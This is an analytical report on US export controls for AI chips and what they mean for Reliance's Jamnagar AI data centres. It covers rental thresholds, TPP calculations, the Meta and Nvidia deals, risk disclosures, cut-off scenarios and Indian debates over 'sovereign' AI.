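The threshold is low by the standards of a modern data centre. Dividing it by the TPP of each chip gives these numbers:

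| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

If each B200 needs 1,600 to 2,400 watts of site power, as assumed earlier, 333 of them would need between 0.5 and 0.8 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the power of a one-gigawatt campus. The threshold is less than half of the annual allowance for small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule.

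The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies only to the computing power that a data centre supplies to these customers. Reliance could fill Jamnagar with Nvidia chips and rent them to Indian, American or European companies without coming near the threshold, but a single large contract with a Chinese AI developer would probably exceed it.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading such a contract across several buildings. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system. The control also covers indirect access, so Jio would need to know who was using capacity it sold through a reseller. The Indian subsidiary of a Chinese phone maker would count as Chinese, however long it had operated in India.

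An operator that bought chips for another purpose also needs a licence if it later starts supplying more than the threshold to these customers, even if it was not party to the original export. Data centres that were supplying above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

These obligations are much lighter for Reliance than the conditions for national validated end user status would have been. It must check its customers' ownership, but it does not have to send BIS a customer list or accept a limit on its own computing power. It gives up renting computing power on a large scale to Chinese AI companies, which has never been part of its announced plans.

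### Indian commentary and the bill in Congress

Some Indian commentators saw the rule as an opportunity. A Hindi article in Patrika (2026) suggested that restrictions on Southeast Asia could help India become a global data centre hub, and named Reliance, Adani and Tata as companies building large projects. Shipments to Southeast Asia seem to have been disrupted. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) described a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia.

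India's gain may be smaller than this suggests. Chinese companies that lose access to data centres in Malaysia cannot simply move to Jamnagar, because the limit on renting to them applies there too. American cloud companies are exempt from the new country licences, so they have little reason to leave. India's most likely customers are Asian and European companies that want capacity quickly and would otherwise rent it from a Southeast Asian operator.

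Other Indian coverage focused on China. Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* (2026) reported a warning from the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could disrupt semiconductor supply chains and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. In *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that the four Southeast Asian countries faced restrictions because they had served as transshipment networks.

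Suppliers are also adding their own conditions. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026) reported that sellers had warned neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, against Chinese customers. Nvidia had cautioned buyers before the rule took effect. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026), Nvidia would not, for now, sell to customers who rented out more than half of their GPUs. That policy would be a serious problem for a cloud business such as Jio's if it applied to every buyer, but Nvidia may have meant something narrower, since the warning concerned Chinese access.

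Congress is considering a more lasting version of the rental controls. *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the Remote Access Security Act had passed the House of Representatives by mid-November. The bill would give the Commerce Department power to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips through rented data centres abroad. BIS can revise its rule after public comments close on 19 January 2027, but an Act of Congress would keep the department's power in place under later administrations.

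## What Reliance has built since 2025, and whether it is sovereign AI

Reliance announced a new AI business, Reliance Intelligence, on 29 August 2025, three and a half months after Washington announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. Mukesh Ambani introduced it at the company's annual shareholder meeting, according to *Full text* (2025) from Firstpost, a news site that Reliance owns. The business was to build AI data centres and sell AI services to consumers, companies and governments.

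Jio's head of strategy, Anshuman Thakur, said Reliance Intelligence would develop the infrastructure and "take solutions to market through Jio", Outlook Money reported. The same article mentioned a 70:30 joint venture with Meta to make AI tools for businesses, and described the Jamnagar campus as a partnership with Google Cloud. Reliance was therefore relying on three American companies, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

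Reliance's planned spending also grew. In its annual report for 2025–26, the company said it was investing ₹10 lakh crore (₹10 trillion, or about $105 billion) in data centres of several gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable. That is about one and a half times what the whole group spent on capital projects in the previous five years. The two commitments that have dates are much smaller.

### The Meta lease

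On 10 June 2026 Reliance agreed to develop a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar and lease capacity in it to Meta. In *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026), Reliance Industries promised to deliver the centre within two years, with an option to expand. Reliance will design and build the site, supply renewable power and network connections, and provide "fully managed operational services". Desalinated seawater will cool the site. Constantin (2026), in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*, linked the deal to large American technology companies' search for cheaper power and land.

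The announcement did not name a chip supplier or specify who would own the chips. If Meta owns them, the arrangement resembles the kind that the AI Diffusion Rule would have favoured, with an American company as the tenant, but the rule might not have let Reliance help run the site.

The building is also meant to serve Meta's global infrastructure, so its location in Gujarat does not reserve its computing power for Indian users.

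### The first 120 megawatts

Nine days later, Reliance gave shareholders its most specific account so far of its own computing plans. Akash Ambani, Mukesh's son and the managing director of Jio Platforms, said the company was building "India's sovereign AI backbone" at Jamnagar. According to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026), the first 120 megawatts would come into service by the end of 2026 and run on solar power from Reliance's site in Kutch, also in Gujarat.

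Akash Ambani added that Reliance was "operationalising" an initial fleet of Nvidia GB300s, equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s for inference (running finished AI models). He said capacity could grow to the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s once all 120 megawatts were operating. He did not say in the speech how many GB300s Reliance had bought, or whether the initial fleet was already at Jamnagar.

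It is unconfirmed whether any of this is operating yet. In June, Reliance described the 120-megawatt phase as still to come, and its deadline is a few weeks away. Business Standard reported Nvidia's agreement to supply the campus in November, but did not describe a working data centre there. Meta's building is due by June 2028. Together the two projects total 288 megawatts, less than a third of the gigawatt Mukesh Ambani announced in 2024.

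### Comparing the fleet with the old limits

Reliance and the AI Diffusion Rule both counted in H100s, but the rule used TPP, which depends only on peak speed and bit length. Reliance compared how well the chips run models, which also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips.

Converting GB300s into an equivalent number of H100s can give twice as high a figure if the conversion ignores bit length. A GB300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. One GB300 therefore equals 7.6 H100s in operations per second. TPP gives each 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, so the same GB300 counted as 3.8 H100s under the rule.

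Reliance has not published its conversion rate. The table works out its figures both ways.

| Reliance's figure | At 3.8 H100s per GB300 | At 7.6 H100s per GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 H100-equivalents | 19,800 GB300s; 1.19 billion TPP | 9,900 GB300s; 594 million TPP |
| 200,000 H100-equivalents | 52,800 GB300s; 3.17 billion TPP | 26,400 GB300s; 1.58 billion TPP |

India's country allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP. **The initial fleet would have used between 75% and 150% of it, and the full 120-megawatt phase would have needed two to four times the allocation.** The rule would have left room for that phase only if BIS had approved Reliance as a national validated end user. With that status, Reliance could have owned 4.27 billion TPP by the end of 2026, and the full phase would have taken between 37% and 74% of that.

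The electricity supply suggests that the higher TPP figures are more accurate. Dividing 120 megawatts among 52,800 chips gives about 2,300 watts each, which is within the range assumed earlier for a B200 and its share of the site. With 26,400 chips, the figure would be 4,500 watts each, which looks too high for a full building, though Reliance may be leaving room for more chips later.

### Export controls in Reliance's risk disclosures

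Reliance Industries' *Risk and Governance*, the risk section of its 2025–26 annual report, does not mention export controls or the supply of chips, although the company plans to spend $105 billion on data centres full of American chips that Washington could restrict. It discusses sanctions only as something that can affect commodity prices. Its entry on regulation refers in general terms to changing requirements "across jurisdictions".

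Jio filed a draft prospectus for its share offer on the day of the June shareholder meeting. The summary from Jio Platforms lists ten main internal risks, including the renewal of its radio spectrum, network failures, debt and the loss of customers. It includes a warning that Jio depends on a small group of companies for its towers and fibre, but no similar warning about processors. Outlook Money's *Straight Out Of Science Fiction* (2026) lists five of the more unusual technology risks in the full draft, including deepfakes and competition from satellites, and none of the five concerns export controls.

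Jio's omission of the risk is partly understandable, because its offer was to raise money mainly to repay debt at its mobile network business, and Reliance Intelligence is the part of the group investing in AI infrastructure. That does not explain why the parent company's annual report also omitted it. Reliance may have judged the risk too small to list once the Trump administration had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, although the rule had not been formally rescinded when the annual report came out.

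### What Reliance means by "sovereign"

At the June meeting, Mukesh Ambani said several years of wars and broken supply chains had shown that India had to become *atma nirbhar*, or self-reliant, in critical technologies. He said the country should make "AI self-sufficiency" a national mission and "should not be a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere".

Akash Ambani's version was more modest. He said that no company could build the future alone and that the right course was to combine the best foreign technology with Indian infrastructure, Indian expertise and "India-first governance". On this view, AI is sovereign if an Indian company owns the data centre, keeps the data in the country and runs the service under Indian law, and the origin of the chips matters less.

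Jensen Huang's advice that India should not export data to import intelligence fits the same definition, because it is about where the computing happens. A chip supplier can support that position. Business Standard saw the IndiaAI Mission as an attempt to follow the advice, but noted that much of the resulting "intelligence" would run on Nvidia's chips.

Local computing has advantages even if every chip is imported. Indian courts and regulators have direct authority over a data centre in Gujarat, and Indian customers do not have to compete for space in data centres abroad. Business Standard reported that Indian founders were struggling to get GPUs, and that some would delay becoming profitable to secure them. Akash Ambani called the scarcity and cost of computing the biggest obstacle to AI in India, and a large domestic supplier would help with both.

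Reliance uses "sovereign" more strictly in its satellite business, though. In the same speech, Akash Ambani said Jio would lease capacity on foreign satellites for now, while building its own ground stations and considering its own "sovereign" constellation. The leased satellites were a stopgap on the way to "long-term sovereign capability". By that standard, a campus full of Nvidia chips would also be a stopgap.

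### The case against relying on foreign technology

Critics of this dependence want India to control the technology as well as the buildings that house it. In 2025 the Global Trade Research Initiative, a Delhi think tank run by the former trade official Ajay Srivastava, called for a "Digital Swaraj Mission" to reduce the country's reliance on American software and cloud services. *Swaraj* means self-rule and was a slogan of the independence movement. These critics worry that a foreign government, or a supplier acting on its orders, could withdraw technology that Indian companies need every day.

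Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, who takes a middle position, has long argued that no country can be self-sufficient in semiconductors because the supply chain is spread over too many specialised companies, and that India should work with partners. In this view, it is enough to have several suppliers and to be useful enough to them that a cut-off would hurt both sides.

The disagreement is easier to judge by considering what would happen at Jamnagar if the United States stopped supplying India. No cutoff is expected, and American policy has been moving the other way, but the Commerce Secretary can end India's exemption without a new law.

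### What a cut-off would do

**Deliveries of new chips would stop first.** Southeast Asian buyers reportedly faced such a halt in November 2026. China faced a similar one in April 2025, when new controls on the H20 led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge and, in Huang's words, "effectively closed" a $50 billion market. For Reliance, this would be the most expensive part of a cut-off because most of the planned campus does not have chips yet. Reliance could be left with land, buildings and solar power but too few processors to use them.

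**An export ban would not switch off chips already installed.** Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switches or backdoors. Business Standard quoted Huang as saying in February 2026 that customers were fully using even six-year-old GPUs in the cloud. Reliance could therefore keep serving Jio's customers for years with the first 120 megawatts, although it would fall further behind competitors with each new generation of chips.

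Reliance would still face limits on how it used those chips. The limit on renting to Chinese companies already applies after chips are delivered, and the United States could add similar conditions. If Reliance ignored them, it would risk losing future supplies, and it has a large international business to protect.

**If supply were cut off, Reliance's fleet would shrink gradually as spare parts ran out.** For illustration, if Reliance had 19,800 GB300s and 5% of those still working failed each year, about 15,300 would be left after five years without replacements. Reliance could slow the decline by storing spares or taking parts from damaged servers.

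**The effect on software would be more uneven.** Installed programs would generally keep running, but without security fixes or support for new kinds of model. Services the supplier runs itself could stop immediately. For example, Nvidia runs its own cloud service inside the cluster of Yotta, an Indian company, under a four-year deal worth more than $1 billion. If Nvidia had to withdraw, Yotta would lose a large source of income.

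The same difference applies to AI models. Jio offers its customers Google AI Pro for free, but Google controls the Gemini models behind it. If Google withdrew the service, Reliance could not keep running it on its own GB300s. The joint venture with Meta is based on Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Reliance said it would host such models in India with "full model transparency and portability". After a cut-off, Reliance could keep running the copies it already had, but it would have no right to better versions.

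Jamnagar would therefore be most independent in running the equipment Reliance already has, and least independent in expanding. This independence has some value, because a hospital or a bank using an open model at Jamnagar would not lose service over a decision in Washington. But Mukesh Ambani's word, "self-sufficiency", is too strong for this limited independence.

### Would mutual dependence protect India?

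American companies would also lose from a cut-off, so Meta, Google and Nvidia would have reason to lobby against it. Meta needs its building at Jamnagar. According to Jio Platforms, a Meta affiliate owns 9.98% of Jio and Google owns 7.73%. Nvidia had more than 4,000 employees in India in 2024, and in August 2026 it made its first investment in an Indian company, the AI start-up Sarvam.

India has less influence as a buyer of chips. In 2024 Huang described India's share of Nvidia's revenue as small, and by July 2026 Nvidia's total revenue had reached $96 billion a quarter. Nvidia said in August that demand was well above what it could supply, so it could probably sell chips meant for Jamnagar to someone else, at least while the shortage lasts.

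Kotasthane's approach of using several suppliers would protect Reliance better against a commercial dispute than against a decision by the US government. Reliance could protect itself against Nvidia's prices or delays by also buying from AMD or using Google's AI chips. Both companies are American, though, and the export rules are based on a chip's performance, regardless of who makes it. The obvious alternative outside American control is Huawei, but BIS warned companies in May 2025 about the risks of using its Ascend chips.

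### Chips that report their location

Some American politicians want more control over chips after export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch chip smuggling to China. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before companies could ship them abroad.

One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the server sending the message is at most about 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. This method cannot identify the building, but with servers in the right places it can show that a chip is still in India.

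Reliance has no evident reason to move its chips out of Jamnagar, so it would have little to hide from such a check. Evidence that the chips stayed there could help India, which must avoid diversion to remain outside the new country controls. The sovereignty objection depends on what happens when a chip fails to report. The system is a form of inspection if BIS only asks questions, but if the chip stops working, a foreign government or company could turn off installed computing, and Reliance would lose the main protection it gets from owning its hardware.

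### India's own chips

Indian factories will not replace Nvidia's chips soon. The most important project is a chip plant at Dholera, also in Gujarat, which the Indian government approved in February 2024. Tata Electronics is developing it with the Taiwanese manufacturer Powerchip. The most advanced process planned there is 28 nanometres, which suits cars, appliances and many industrial products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre-class process from Taiwan's TSMC, which is several generations ahead.

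Designing a chip in India is more realistic than manufacturing one there. In early 2025 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country could have its own GPU within three to five years. An Indian design would reduce dependence on Nvidia's products and software, but making a chip with performance close to Blackwell's would still require a foreign factory, most likely in Taiwan. BIS has kept its authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so if the rules for India changed, even a GPU designed in Bengaluru could need US permission to be shipped to Jamnagar.
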